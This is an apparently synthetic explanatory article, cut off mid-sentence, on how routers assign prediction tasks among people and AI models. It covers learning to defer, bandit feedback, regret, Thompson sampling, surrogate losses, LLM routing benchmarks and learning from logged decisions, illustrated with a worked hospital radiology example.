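# Learning to route prediction tasks among people and AI agents

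## The routing problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Task routing is the problem of deciding which of several people and AI systems should make each prediction when tasks arrive one at a time. The tasks might be scans at a hospital, flagged posts on a social media platform, or questions about next month at a forecasting firm. The router, which is the system that assigns the tasks, usually has to choose before it has everyone's answer. It can learn how reliable each person or AI system is on each kind of task only from results, and which results it receives usually depends on its earlier choices.

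A router has to choose case by case because a single radiologist or AI model is rarely both the best at everything and available for every case. Clinicians do well on the kinds of case they know and less well on others, and AI models also do better on some kinds of case than others. A hospital that sent every scan to its most experienced radiologist would soon exhaust that person.

### Tasks, agents and policies

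Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) introduce notation for the problem in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*. An agent is a person or an AI system that can take a task. Papers on deferral usually say "expert", even when the expert is a second model. The context, written x, is whatever the router can see of a task before assigning it, which might be a referral note and a few numbers that summarise a scan. The agent may see much more than that. A radiologist, for example, looks at the whole scan. Agent a's expertise, written μ_a(x), is its expected reward on tasks with context x. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, expertise is the chance of being right. An assignment policy maps each context to an agent, or to a set of probabilities over agents.

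With two agents, most of the analysis depends on the contextual reward gap, Δ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₂(x), which is the difference between their expertise on the same context x. Agent 1 is the better choice where the gap is positive, and agent 2 is better where it is negative.

Suppose a hospital has one AI model and one radiologist, and 70% of its cases are routine and 30% are rare. The accuracies below are invented, but it is plausible that the AI would be slightly better than the radiologist on routine cases, which it has seen often, and much worse on rare ones.

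| | Routine cases (70%) | Rare cases (30%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.845 |
| Radiologist | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.885 |
| Gap (AI minus radiologist) | +0.05 | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Perfect routing | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The last column gives overall accuracy, weighting each kind of case by how common it is. The AI alone scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845, and the radiologist alone scores 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.885. A router that sends routine cases to the AI and rare ones to the radiologist scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.92. A router that tracked only overall accuracy could not detect that the radiologist, though more accurate overall, is less accurate than the AI on the routine cases that make up 70% of the total.

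The gain from routing, compared with always using one agent, is the share of cases on which the other agent is better, multiplied by the average gap on those cases. Compared with using the radiologist alone, the gain is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, or 35 more right answers per thousand cases. Compared with using the AI alone, it is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. Real models can also be weaker overall but better on some subjects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, Wu and colleagues measured an overall accuracy of 0.47 for the language model LLaMA-13B and 0.32 for Cohere Small, but Cohere Small did better on college chemistry.

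The "perfect" router has both agents' accuracies on both kinds of case, but no advance knowledge of which agent will be right about a particular scan. If the two agents' errors were independent, at least one of them would be right on about 98% of cases, and a router with a richer context could close part of the gap between the perfect router's accuracy and that figure.

The figure of 0.92 also depends on the router being able to tell rare cases from routine ones before anybody has read the scan. This is a strong assumption, since someone may have to read the scan to find out whether the case is rare. Suppose the router never mistakes a routine case for a rare one but identifies only half of the rare ones. Sending those to the radiologist and everything else to the AI then scores 0.8825, slightly worse than giving the radiologist everything. In this example, the router has to identify more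 than about 53% of the rare cases for splitting the work to score higher than the radiologist alone.

### What the router gets to see

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sorts learning problems by what the learner observes after each choice. With full-information feedback, the router learns how every agent did or would have done. Similarly, an investor who buys one stock still sees how the prices of all the others changed. The hospital would have full-information feedback if the AI and the radiologist both read every scan and a biopsy later settled each case. Datasets for training deferral systems commonly provide this kind of feedback. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil et al., 2026) notes that standard batch training uses the true label and every expert's prediction. In live operation, getting full-information feedback would mean paying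 a radiologist to read every scan, which removes much of the reason for having a router.

With bandit feedback, the router learns only how the chosen agent did. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler sees the payout of only the machine just played. If the AI gets the scan, the hospital eventually finds out whether the AI was right, but not what the radiologist would have said.

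Some settings fall between these two. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a router that has its own prediction and can buy answers from outside experts. The outcome always arrives, so the router can score its own prediction every time, but it can score an expert only after buying that expert's answer. A hospital is in much the same position if its AI reads every scan at almost no cost and the true diagnosis always comes in. It can score the AI on every scan, but the radiologist only on the scans the radiologist reads.

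Selective feedback is more limiting, because the truth appears only after some choices. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives lending and hiring as examples. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees job performance only from the people it hires. In routing, a system typically learns the truth only when it defers, meaning it hands a task from a model to another agent, usually a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which accepting a language model's answer does not reveal whether it was correct. Deferring reveals the correct label, but only once the reviewers have worked through their queue.

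Saketos and colleagues assume that reviewers always give the correct answer, but the hospital's radiologist is right on only 90% of routine cases. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and the AI and the radiologist err independently. The AI, which is right on 95% of these cases, then agrees with the radiologist on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of them. A router that took the radiologist's reading as the truth would estimate the AI's accuracy at 86% and the radiologist's at 100%. It would then have no reason, on accuracy alone, to give the AI any routine cases.

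### Regret

Regret is the reward lost over a run of tasks compared with a stated best policy. If a_t is the agent that the router chose for task t, and the benchmark is the policy that always picks the best agent for the context, regret after T tasks is

R(T) = Σ_t [ max_a μ_a(x_t) − μ_{a_t}(x_t) ].

In the hospital, sending a rare case to the AI adds 0.25 to the expected regret, and sending a routine case to the radiologist adds 0.05. The other two pairings add nothing. Sending a thousand cases to the radiologist therefore produces an expected regret of 700 × 0.05 = 35, and sending them to the AI produces 300 × 0.25 = 75.

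Low regret against one benchmark implies little about regret against another. In the basic bandit problem, as Slivkins describes it, there are no contexts and the benchmark is the best single agent. By that standard, always using the radiologist has no regret. For ordinary deferral, Montreuil and colleagues define regret against the best router in a fixed class, chosen with hindsight for the whole run. Wu and colleagues compare with the best policy that keeps each agent within its share of the work, and Saketos and colleagues compare with the best policy subject to the same review queue.

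Theorists care mostly about how regret grows with the number of tasks, T. The loss per task shrinks towards zero if regret grows like √T or log T, whereas a router whose regret grows in proportion to T keeps making the same share of bad assignments forever.

### Learning from counts

When there are only a few kinds of task, the router can keep a record of each agent's accuracy on each kind. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) does this by dividing tasks into regions, such as the subjects of an exam, and maintaining a probability distribution over each agent's accuracy in each region.

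The usual choice for right-or-wrong results is the Beta distribution. Beta(s, f) is a curve over the possible accuracies p between 0 and 1, with height proportional to p^(s−1) × (1−p)^(f−1) and mean s/(s+f). Beta(1,1) is flat, so every accuracy starts out equally plausible. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the updating rule, which adds 1 to s for a right answer and 1 to f for a wrong one. The tallies of agents that did not get the task don't change. The curve narrows as s + f grows.

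Suppose that after a few weeks the AI has been right on 6 of its 10 rare cases and the radiologist on 4 of 5. Starting from Beta(1,1), the AI's distribution is now Beta(7,5), with mean 7/12 = 0.583. The radiologist's is Beta(5,2), with mean 5/7 = 0.714. Both means are lower than the raw fractions of 0.6 and 0.8, because the flat starting curve counts as one success and one failure and so pulls small samples towards a half. (Bhatt and colleagues use the peak of the curve instead of the mean, which with a flat start gives back the raw fraction.)

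Both estimates are still quite uncertain. The middle 95% of the AI's distribution runs from 0.31 to 0.83, and the radiologist's from 0.36 to 0.96. Given this evidence, the AI has about a 26% chance of being better than the radiologist on rare cases.

Tallies stop working when there are many contexts. If a hospital split its cases by suspected disease, scanner and age group, many combinations would have one case or none, and the hospital would need a statistical model that draws on similar cases to make each estimate. Wu and colleagues fit logistic regressions and decision trees for this purpose. The question of what to do with an uncertain estimate is the same whether it comes from a tally or a model.

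### Choosing the next agent

A rare case now arrives, and a greedy rule sends it to the agent with the highest estimated accuracy. That agent is the radiologist, at 0.714 against 0.583, and the choice happens to be right.

An upper-confidence-bound rule ranks agents by how good they could plausibly be. UCB1, as Slivkins presents it, takes the agent's average reward and adds a confidence radius of √(2 log T / n), where T is the number of such tasks expected and n is the number the agent has already had. An agent can rank high because it has done well or because the router has hardly tried it. If the hospital expects 1,000 rare cases, the bounds are 0.6 + 1.18 = 1.78 for the AI and 0.8 + 1.66 = 2.46 for the radiologist. Both exceed 1, the highest possible accuracy, because the formula adds a wide margin when the sample is small. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey, describes a variant called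 Bayes-UCB that takes the bound from the Beta curve instead. If the bound is the upper end of the 95% range, the AI gets 0.83 and the radiologist 0.96. Both versions send the case to the radiologist.

Thompson sampling draws one accuracy at random from each agent's curve and sends the case to the agent with the higher draw. Each agent's chance of getting the case therefore equals the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. Here the radiologist gets the case with probability 0.74 and the AI with 0.26. This is called exploration, which means assigning a task partly to learn about an agent and not only to get the best expected answer now.

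The greedy rule can fail after an unlucky start. Suppose the radiologist has had only two rare cases and got one of them wrong, which happens about a quarter of the time to someone whose true accuracy is 0.85.

| Record on rare cases | Distribution | Mean | Middle 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 6 of 10 | Beta(7,5) | 0.583 | 0.31 to 0.83 |
| Radiologist, 4 of 5 | Beta(5,2) | 0.714 | 0.36 to 0.96 |
| Radiologist, 1 of 2 | Beta(2,2) | 0.500 | 0.09 to 0.91 |

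The greedy rule now picks the AI, whose mean so far is 0.583, over the radiologist, whose mean is 0.500. With more cases the AI's mean will settle near its true value of 0.60. That is still above 0.500, so the radiologist will probably never get another rare case, and the router will have no new data to correct its low estimate of the radiologist. Expected accuracy on each later rare case will be 0.25 lower than if the radiologist handled it. The upper-confidence-bound rule sends the case to the radiologist at once, because the radiologist's upper bound of 0.91 is higher than the AI's 0.83. Thompson sampling sends it to the radiologist with probability 0.38, and if it picks the AI this time, it will soon try the radiologist again.

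Russo and colleagues simulated the same trap. They gave three options success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and ran each rule 10,000 times, with 1,000 rounds per run. The greedy rule sometimes settled permanently on an inferior option, while Thompson sampling had settled on the best one by the end of the vast majority of runs. They also explain that ε-greedy, which adds occasional random choices to the greedy rule, is wasteful because those choices go as often to an option that is almost certainly not the best as to one that has barely been tried.

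Bandit feedback causes the trap. If the hospital saw both agents' results on every scan, later results would correct the impression left by the radiologist's bad start, no matter who got the next case. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) states that the greedy rule's regret stays below a fixed bound under full information, however long the run, but grows linearly under bandit feedback.

The number of trials the router needs depends on the gap. Slivkins analyses a rule that gives tasks to all the remaining agents in turn and drops one when its upper bound falls below another's lower bound. An inferior agent with gap Δ then gets at most on the order of log T / Δ² tasks and causes regret of at most the order of log T / Δ. By this reckoning, the hospital may need 25 times as many trials to separate its agents on routine cases, where the gap is 0.05, as on rare ones, where it is 0.25. Each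 mistaken routine assignment adds only a fifth as much regret, so the total regret from learning about routine cases is about five times as high.

With selective feedback, the danger is overrating an agent rather than underrating it. Under bandit feedback, an overrated agent gets more work, and the results soon correct the estimate. But when only human review reveals the truth, an overrated AI's answers are accepted without review, so the estimate isn't corrected. Suppose the AI is right on 60% of rare cases but happens to get the first four reviewed ones right, which has a probability of about 0.13. Its estimated accuracy is then 5/6, or about 0.83. If that is high enough for the router to stop sending rare cases to review, the estimate will stay at 0.83 while the AI keeps getting 40% of them wrong. Saketos and colleagues therefore judge the AI by a lower confidence bound instead of the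 usual optimistic estimate. The less evidence there is about the AI's accuracy, the more of its answers the router sends to review, and the reviews supply the missing labels.

### Where the problem came from

Most of this theory is older than the AI systems that now make routing worthwhile. Thompson proposed his sampling rule in 1933, for clinical trials that compare two treatments. According to *Online Stochastic Linear Optimization under One-bit Feedback* (2015), the standard bandit problem goes back to Robbins in 1952, Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically when the best option is clearly separated from the next, and Auer and colleagues proved in 2002 that a simple upper-confidence-bound rule achieves that rate. With online crowdsourcing, the options to choose among became people. *Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing Markets* (2013) describes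 choosing workers as they arrive as a relatively new problem, whereas inferring the right label from several workers' answers has been studied for decades, classically with the Dawid-Skene model. *Adaptive Task Assignment for Crowdsourced Classification* (2013) studied which tasks to give each worker, and *Bandit-Based Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (2015) treated this as a contextual bandit problem, matching workers to task types instead of looking for one best worker. A separate line of work begins with classifiers that have a reject option, which lets them decline to answer when unsure and which Chow analysed in 1970. Dang and colleagues describe learning to defer as a generalisation of this, in which the declined case goes to an expert.

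### The approaches and the questions that divide them

Current work takes five main approaches to the routing problem. Standard learning to defer measures each agent's expertise before deployment, on data the agents have already labelled. Contextual bandit methods estimate expertise during operation, and accept some poor assignments in order to learn. Two other approaches deal with limited capacity. One puts a shadow price on each agent's capacity, so that a busy agent gets a task only if it is better than the alternatives by some margin. The other uses the length of the human review queue to set how uncertain an AI's answer must be before a person reviews it. The fifth approach treats the chosen agent's answer as evidence for the router to correct or combine, rather than as final.

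A single system could use several of these at once. Which are worth their cost depends on questions that the mathematics leaves open. Agents may differ too little, in contexts a router can recognise, for routing to beat always using the best one. Feedback may be too sparse or too expensive to learn from without a lot of experimenting. It is also unsettled whether an algorithm or the people who rely on the answer should choose the agent. Researchers also disagree about what human review is for. If its only purpose is accuracy, a router can weigh its benefit against its cost, as it would for any other input. If review also exists to hold someone accountable, or to catch failures that nobody has measured yet, a router that maximises expected accuracy will use it too little.

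## The case for measuring expertise before deployment

A hospital that wants to divide scans between an AI model and a radiologist usually has archived scans whose diagnoses are now certain. It can run the AI on a sample of them, pay the radiologist to read the same sample, and fit the router to the results. The router then starts with an estimate of each agent's expertise, so the hospital doesn't have to send live cases to an agent just to find out how good it is.

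Old scans also allow a fairer comparison. In live work a senior radiologist may get the hardest cases and so look less accurate than a junior colleague, but in a shared sample everyone reads the same cases. In the running example, about 220 routine scans read by both the AI and the radiologist are enough to make the expected accuracy gap of 0.05 twice its standard error, if the two err independently. Getting the same evidence by splitting live cases evenly between them would take 440 patients, and the 220 who went to the radiologist would receive about 11 more wrong diagnoses than the AI would have given them.

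The hospital can also test the finished routing rule. With every agent's answers on scans kept out of training, it can measure any rule's accuracy by averaging the scores of the answers the rule would have picked. A thousand of these scans would usually be enough to show that the earlier router, which identified only half of the rare cases, adds less than the 3.5 points that perfect routing would add to the radiologist's accuracy. The hospital could then drop that router before it affected anyone.

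### The deferral loss

Learning to defer is the standard way to train a router on data of this kind. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, define a single-stage form, in which one model learns both to answer and to defer. The model, h, gives a score to every possible answer and to every agent it could defer to, and it takes the option with the highest score. Its loss on a task with context x and true label y is

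L(h, x, y) = 1[h answers and is wrong] + Σ_j c_j(x, y) · 1[h defers to agent j].

Here 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and c_j for deferring to agent j. Usually c_j is 1 if agent j gets the task wrong and 0 otherwise, but a developer can add a fee for the agent's time. If the hospital sets a fee of β per reading, the average loss on a rare case is 0.40 when the AI answers and 0.15 + β when the radiologist does. Deferring therefore lowers the average loss as long as β is below 0.25, the size of the contextual reward gap. On routine cases, deferring raises the average loss even without a fee, because the AI is more accurate.

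A hospital that buys its AI from a vendor probably can't retrain it. In the two-stage variant, the developer trains an ordinary prediction model first, then leaves it fixed and treats it as one more agent. The second stage fits only the allocation rule, r, and the loss is the cost of whichever agent the rule picks:

L(r, x, y) = Σ_k c_k(x, y) · 1[r(x) = k].

In the doctoral thesis *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), Mao calls this variant crucial in practice for many applications.

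Both losses are hard to minimise directly because they change in jumps. Training normally makes small changes to a model's parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss. But a small change almost never affects which option has the highest score, so the loss stays the same and can't be used to choose a direction.

Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. For a two-stage rule with two agents, Mao and colleagues give the example

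L = c₁ log(1 + e^(r₁ − r₂)) + c₂ log(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores that the rule gives the two agents. If agent 1 was wrong and agent 2 was right, only the first term is left, and training reduces it by lowering agent 1's score relative to agent 2's. Over many similar cases the costs average out to C₁ and C₂. Setting the derivative with respect to r₁ − r₂ to zero gives the minimum at

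r₁ − r₂ = log(C₂ / C₁),

which is positive exactly when agent 1 has the lower average cost. With the AI as agent 1 and no fee, the difference is log(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 on routine cases and log(0.15/0.40) = −0.98 on rare ones, so the rule sends each kind of case to the right agent. The scores do not measure the contextual reward gap, though. The gap is five times as large on rare cases, while the score difference is only 1.4 times as large.

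A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if minimising it over all possible rules also minimises the deferral loss. In practice, training searches a narrower class of rules, such as linear ones, and the rule in that class with the lowest surrogate loss may not be the best router. Researchers therefore also look for realizable consistency, which means that if some rule in the class has zero deferral loss, minimising the surrogate within the class also achieves zero deferral loss. A surrogate can have either property without the other. For some surrogates, the amount of avoidable surrogate loss also limits how much avoidable deferral loss can remain. In the logistic example above, this limit grows with the square root of the avoidable surrogate loss, so reducing the limit tenfold requires reducing that loss a hundredfold.

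Much of the field's history is a search for surrogates with these properties. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues credit Madras and colleagues with first framing learning to defer around human decisions, in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag adapted cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, to the problem in 2020. Mozannar and others showed in 2023 that this surrogate and two later ones lack realizable consistency. Mao and colleagues supply surrogates with both properties for several agents, but for more than two agents their two-stage guarantees assume that at most one agent is right on any case. This assumption is far from true of competent radiologists, who agree on most scans.

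The practical gains from better surrogates look small. Mao and colleagues tested theirs on four image datasets, with simulated agents that each knew some of the classes, and in the two-stage tests it beat the earlier surrogate by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. The effect on workload was much larger. In a single-stage test on photographs of house numbers, the new surrogate deferred 73% of cases and reached 96.1% accuracy, while an older one deferred 21% and reached 95.8%. The loss in these tests counted only errors, so training did not favor deferring fewer cases. A hospital that trained its router this way could pay for three times as many readings as it needed.

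### Routers for language models

The training data for a deferral loss is a table with a row for each task and a column for each agent, and someone has to fill in every cell. This is easiest with language models, because they answer cheaply and can all take the same test. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 400,000 scored answers from 33 models on 21 datasets, using about $2,800 in fees and 1,000 hours of computing on their own hardware. Anyone can now train and compare routers on these answers without running the models again.

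A typical router converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, predicts each model's chance of answering correctly, subtracts a penalty for the model's price, and picks the model with the highest score. One of the simplest methods, k-nearest neighbours, finds the stored queries most similar to the new one and chooses the model that did best on them.

More elaborate methods have added little. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five benchmarks, and nearest neighbours came within 0.1 points of the best average accuracy. The best routers were still 10 to 30 points below an oracle that picks a model with a right answer whenever there is one. No real router could close all of that gap, but ten times as much training data, larger encoders and fine-tuning together added only 1.24 points on average. Li and colleagues found that several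 recent methods, including the commercial router OpenRouter, failed to beat the best single model. They suggest that much of the gain from routing comes from distinguishing broad subjects such as mathematics and code.

### Buying fewer answers

If ten times as many rows add so little, a developer may not need to fill the whole table. *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (Lai, Bian and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long a router takes to recover the cost of collecting the table. If the table costs C₀ and the router saves ΔC per query compared with always using the best single model, the router breaks even after C₀/ΔC queries. The paper's router needed only 33–41% of the available answers to match or beat the accuracy of routers trained on all of them. On one benchmark it broke even after 5,300 queries, compared with 11,500 for the quickest of those routers to break even. On another, where routing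 saved little, the figures were 1.23 million and 11.6 million.

Human answers cost far more than a model's, so asking for fewer answers matters more when the agents are hospital staff than when they are models. DeSalvo and colleagues study how few agent answers a deferral router needs when the true labels are already known. Their algorithm starts with a large set of candidate routing rules and goes through the labelled tasks one at a time. For each task, it picks one agent at random and uses the surrogate loss to measure how much the remaining candidates disagree about that agent. It then asks the agent for an answer with probability equal to the largest disagreement between any two candidates. If the candidates all agree, the answer could not help choose between them, and the algorithm usually doesn't ask for it.

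Each answer the algorithm requests gets a weight of 1/(q·p), where q is the chance of picking that agent and p is the chance of then asking it. With two equally likely agents and p = 0.25, the weight is 8, because only one in eight such answers is collected. This weighting keeps every candidate's estimated loss correct on average. The algorithm then drops any candidate whose estimated loss exceeds the lowest estimate by more than a margin, which shrinks roughly as 1/√t after t tasks.

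With high probability, the final rule's expected surrogate loss is within twice that margin of the best candidate's. If the best candidate has zero surrogate loss, the number of purchased answers grows roughly as √T over T tasks, or logarithmically under a sharper analysis. A full table needs T answers from every agent. If the best candidate is poor, the bound on purchases grows in proportion to T and is a much weaker guarantee. The analysis also assumes that at least one agent is right on every task.

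In experiments on ten public datasets, the algorithm matched the accuracy of training on every agent's answer to every task. It used 35–40% of the answers when there were two agents, and less than 30% when there were more. Most of this reduction comes from asking at most one agent per task, which halves the number of answers when there are two agents. Choosing when to ask cut the remaining answers by another 20–30%. The agents were simulated specialists, each always right on one class and guessing at random on the rest. Real radiologists are much more alike in skill, so a hospital would probably need more readings to tell them apart.

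### Do bandit methods fit?

Reid and colleagues had treated deferral to one expert as a bandit problem with a budget, but DeSalvo and colleagues argue that bandit methods are a poor fit for deciding which answers to buy. A bandit algorithm tries to collect as much reward as possible during its run, but a developer gathering training data cares only about how well the final router works. A standard bandit algorithm also has to choose an agent in every round, whereas DeSalvo and colleagues' algorithm saves money by often choosing none. Finally, an answer's value here depends on how many candidate rules it can eliminate. An answer from a weak agent may be more useful than one from a strong agent, so rewarding accuracy would send queries to the wrong agents.

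This is right about the usual bandit objective, but it doesn't show that bandit techniques are useless for collecting data. Bandit theory has a branch called pure exploration, which judges an algorithm only by its final choice. Lai and colleagues also provide a practical test, because they buy answers with an upper-confidence-bound rule. They compared it with other ways of choosing four models to try on each training query:

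| How the developer picks models to test | Best accuracy | Running cost, relative to best single model | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | 63.4% | 0.23 | 5,300 |
| Highest estimated quality | 62.9% | 0.26 | 5,900 |
| At random | 61.8% | 0.30 | 3,800 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 61.4% | 0.34 | 4,000 |

The bandit rule produced the most accurate router, which was also the cheapest to run. Picking only by uncertainty, which seems closest to simply gathering information, did worst on both measures. This is probably because a router needs precise estimates only for models it might choose, so learning exactly how bad a weak model is wastes money. Random picks broke even sooner because they happened to cost less. These results come from a single benchmark.

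Lai and colleagues' results also support part of the objection. BaRP, a router that learns through bandit interactions, took 114,000 queries to break even on the same benchmark, because the accounting included every interaction. A developer is therefore better off using a bandit rule for choosing queries than running a full bandit algorithm on archived tasks.

None of the three complaints applies to a router in live use, where somebody has to handle every case and a correct diagnosis is valuable even if the router learns nothing from it. DeSalvo and colleagues' argument is about how to build a training set, and it doesn't settle whether a hospital should keep learning after the router goes live.

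### Learning from old decisions

Many organisations have never had several agents work on the same tasks, but they have years of records. A content platform's logs, for example, show each moderator's decision and its outcome, but not the outcome the opposite decision would have had. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021) train both an algorithm and a router on records like these.

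Gao and colleagues correct for the missing outcomes by reweighting. Suppose moderators removed 80 of 100 similar posts and left 20 up, and leaving the post up was correct for 15 of those 20. To estimate how often leaving up all 100 would have been correct, each of the 20 records gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so that together they represent all 100 posts. The estimate is 15 × 5 / 100 = 0.75. In general, if people chose decision a with probability π₀(a|x) and the new algorithm would choose it with probability π(a|x), a record with reward r counts as r · π(a|x)/π₀(a|x). Rare decisions can get very large weights, which make the estimate unstable, so they cap the weights at 10 and accept some bias.

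The router learns a probability d(x) of sending each case to a person. Training maximises

Σ_i { d(x_i) · [r_i − C(x_i)] + [1 − d(x_i)] · r_i · π(a_i|x_i)/π₀(a_i|x_i) },

where C is the cost of a human decision. The human part needs no reweighting, because people made the decisions in the log. With several people, the method also divides by each person's chance of having received the case.

All of this assumes that the log records everything that influenced both the decision and its outcome. If doctors gave a milder treatment to patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, the milder treatment will look worse than it is. No test on the log alone can rule this out. The assumption is especially problematic for routing, because a main reason to involve people is that they often have information that the router lacks. Gao and colleagues therefore exclude such private information from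 their model.

On simulated data with three imperfect human decision-makers, training the algorithm and router together beat either the people or the algorithm alone. Gao and colleagues then used real answers from five crowd workers, who had labelled text from biomedical journals with accuracies between 64% and 93%. The table gives total reward on 300 test items. The last column is calculated from the best worker's overall accuracy of 93%.

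| Cost per human decision | Random worker | Algorithm | Router, random worker | Router that picks the worker | Best worker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 250.3 | 270.4 | 279 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 237.5 | 257.3 | 264 |
| 0.10 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 239.7 | 245.2 | 249 |
| 0.30 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 230.3 | 229.8 | 189 |

The router that picks the worker did much better than a randomly chosen worker and correctly avoided the weakest one. But Gao and colleagues did not compare it with the best worker, who would probably have beaten it at every cost up to 0.10. At a cost of 0.30, the algorithm alone was at least as good. In this experiment, the router mostly learned which workers were good overall, and there is little sign that matching workers to particular items helped.

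Training the two parts together also helped less as the algorithm improved. On a set of images labelled by 18 workers, joint training scored 79.2 and two-stage training scored 77.1 when the algorithm was a very small neural network. With a somewhat larger network, the scores were 86.4 and 86.3. A hospital that can't retrain its AI may therefore lose little by using two-stage training, provided the AI is good.

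Reweighting fails completely for decisions that nobody ever made. If moderators removed every post of some kind, the log has no examples of leaving one up, so there is nothing to reweight. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) propose assuming that when people always make the same choice, the alternative is worse.

Filling in missing outcomes from people's consistent choices is often reasonable. On 463 posts in a hate-speech dataset where annotators' choices were almost perfectly predictable, the average reward was 0.478 out of a possible 0.5, compared with 0.038 where they were split nearly evenly. Filling in the missing outcomes raised the router's total reward on that dataset from 76.4 to 102.8, but it raised the algorithm's reward without routing from 76.4 to 104.0. The benefit therefore came from a better algorithm, and routing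 added nothing. The resulting bias is no larger than the loss from people's own consistent mistakes, but the algorithm will learn those mistakes. If moderators have always wrongly removed a certain kind of post, for example, it will do the same.

### When earlier measurements stop applying

A router trained in advance works well only if its training data resemble its current work. In the 2023 study, Gao and colleagues trained a system on clean handwritten digits and tested it on digits in street photographs. With a human cost of 0.05, simulated people earned a total reward of 43,066 and the algorithm 6,083. The router earned only 19,912 because it kept assigning the algorithm images unlike any in the training data. The router did worse than both the people and the algorithm in two of the three tests that used the crowd workers' biomedical labels and an artificial shift in the texts.

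Gao and colleagues' remedy is a detector that sends unfamiliar cases to people. It matched the human score on the street photographs, but only by sending all of them to people. Gao and colleagues also assumed that people would be equally accurate on both kinds of image. The detector needs tuning on some data from after deployment, so even this safeguard requires measuring again.

New agents are a problem because the table has no column for them. A newly hired radiologist would have to read a sample of old scans before the router could sensibly assign them cases, and a new version of the AI would need the same test. In both of their studies, Gao and colleagues assume that the people in the log will handle future cases, and they leave newcomers to later work. Testing a language model costs little, but developers have to do it often. The strongest models in Li and colleagues' January 2026 collection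 included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced with newer models. Dang and colleagues instead let the router learn online as the pool of agents changes.

Routing itself creates the gaps that are hardest to repair. Suppose the hospital's router works well and sends every routine scan to the AI. After a year of this, its logs contain no routine scans read by the radiologist. If the AI has become less accurate on these scans, the hospital may notice the errors, but it will have no recent evidence that the radiologist would do better. Reweighting can't help, because the radiologist had no chance of getting a routine scan. The hospital could pay for a new set of paired readings every few months, or have the router occasionally send a routine scan to the radiologist and learn from the result.

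## The case for learning expertise while assigning tasks

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the AI's accuracy on routine scans falls from 0.95 to 0.80 while the radiologist's stays at 0.90. A router with fixed estimates keeps sending those scans to the AI, which causes 0.10 × 700 = 70 more wrong diagnoses per thousand cases than the radiologist would. If the router had been sending 5% of routine scans to the radiologist, it would have recent results for both agents and could switch to the radiologist. Before the new scanner arrived, those 35 scans per thousand cases would have caused 35 × 0.05 = 1.75 extra errors.

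Learning from live results also spares the hospital from paying for second readings, because the results come from work that somebody has to do anyway. Live results show how agents perform in working conditions, and a radiologist may read differently at the end of a night shift than in a paid test. A hospital may also have no scans to test agents on. In January 2020, few hospitals had an archive of confirmed Covid-19 scans.

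Like the tasks, the pool of agents changes. Dang and colleagues point out that clinicians work in shifts and get tired, and that automated systems can become unavailable when computing resources run short.

Crowdsourcing platforms faced an extreme form of this problem, because requesters often knew nothing about the workers in advance and many workers submitted spam. *Adaptive Task Assignment for Crowdsourced Classification*, by Ho, Jabbari and Vaughan, derived an assignment algorithm with provably near-optimal performance and showed that adaptive assignment can give more accurate labels at lower cost when the workers are diverse. Unlike a hospital, which cannot choose its next patient, a requester can also choose which item to have labelled next. *Task Selection for Bandit-Based Task Assignment in Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2015) compared several ways of making that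 choice.

### Modelling an agent's expertise

A router that learns from live results needs a model of expertise that it can update with little computation after each result. The simplest such model is the tally that Bhatt and colleagues keep for each agent in each region of the task space. It assumes that someone has divided the tasks into sensible regions, that an agent is equally accurate throughout a region, and that results in one region carry no information about another. With 50 regions and four agents, a hospital would have 200 accuracies to estimate. If the true accuracies are around 0.8, reducing the standard error of each estimate to 0.05 takes 64 results, or 12,800 in total.

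Bhatt and colleagues give the true label as an example of a region for the image dataset CIFAR-10. A live router can't use the true label, since that is what the agent has to predict.

Wu and colleagues use a logistic model to share information between similar tasks. Agent a's expertise is

μ_a(x) = σ(θ_a · x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and θ_a is a list of weights, one for each feature of the context. The router keeps a probability distribution over these weights. The exact distribution has no simple form, so Wu and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian that has mean m and covariance matrix V. After the agent handles a task with context x and earns reward r, which is 1 or 0, the update is

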